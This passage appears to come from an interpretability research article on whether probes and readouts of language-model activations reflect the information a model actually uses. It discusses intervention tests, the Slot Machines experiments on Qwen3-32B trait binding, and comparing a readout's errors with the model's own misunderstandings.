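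An accurate probe does not always give a precise intervention. In a 14-billion-parameter model, *H-Probes* found that including more dimensions, up to 50, made the probe more accurate but removal of the structure less targeted. Diego-Simón and colleagues added relation directions to the activation at the correct answer, which changed how likely the model was to give that answer. This is evidence that the directions matter, but a stronger test would change "helps" to "follows" in the activations and check that the model now names the person who fits the new relation.

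Researchers should also change two operators at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a general method that keeps or removes subsets of features while holding the rest of the activation fixed, then tests whether their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. For some operators, the joint effect should differ from the sum. For example, in "It is not true that Greg is not a nurse", removing either negation should change the answer to "Is Greg a nurse?" from yes to no, but removing both should leave it at yes.

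### Correct outputs that the model does not use

A readout can return a correct proposition from an activation that the model doesn't use to answer questions about that proposition. Chalmers distinguishes the information a state carries, which depends on what the state correlates with, from the use of that information, which depends on what the state causes. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found a clear case where the information a state carries differs from the information the model uses.

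They first gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits. Probes at the end of a sentence could recover both the current character's trait and the previous character's, from two largely separate sets of directions. In a text such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the activations at the end of Bob's sentence would therefore also encode that Alice is tall.

Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether the model uses this copy by replacing activations with those from a text in which Alice had a different trait. Replacing them at Alice's sentence changed whether the model said anyone in the list was tall, but replacing them at Bob's sentence had almost no effect. The results were similar when the model had to name the tall character. The model did use the copy for other tasks, such as working out who came after Alice or whether two neighbouring characters had opposite traits.

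A readout at Bob's sentence could therefore return Tall(Alice) correctly, but that output would not predict how the model answers a question about Alice. The readout could still look right even if the activations at Alice's sentence were wrong. An intervention has to test the use that matters to whoever is monitoring the model.

### When the model's answer departs from the text

A readout could also return correct propositions by interpreting the text itself. Two kinds of wrong answer from the model help detect this. The readout should match the text when the model has understood it but follows an instruction to answer falsely, and should match the model's misunderstanding when the model has misunderstood the text. A readout that does its own parsing would match the text in both cases.

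Feng and colleagues define their task for models that can reliably answer questions about the text. Bogdan and Lindsey provide material for testing cases where the model misunderstands the text, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at completing statements about who does what with which item, and larger open models such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also made regular mistakes. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the combined sentences much better, so testing models like these would need harder texts.

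Suppose a readout for Qwen3-32B returned all four facts correctly every time. Either the readout would be parsing the sentences, or the model would hold information that it can't retrieve. To find out whether the readout follows the model's own interpretation, a researcher could compare their mistakes text by text. If each is right about 55 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on about

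$$0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 50.5\%$$

of two-choice questions. Much higher agreement would suggest that they share an interpretation.

Diego-Simón and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 500 graphs. After adjusting for each graph's complexity, they found that the model gave the correct answer a lower score where the probe's errors were larger. But some relations may be harder for both the probe and the model, so this correlation alone doesn't show that a mistaken relation in the activations causes a wrong answer. The researcher should also correct that relation and check whether the model's answer becomes correct.

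For texts about changing situations, a test should also compare what can be read from the activations before and after the question. This is because *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found no full list of box contents to decode before the question.
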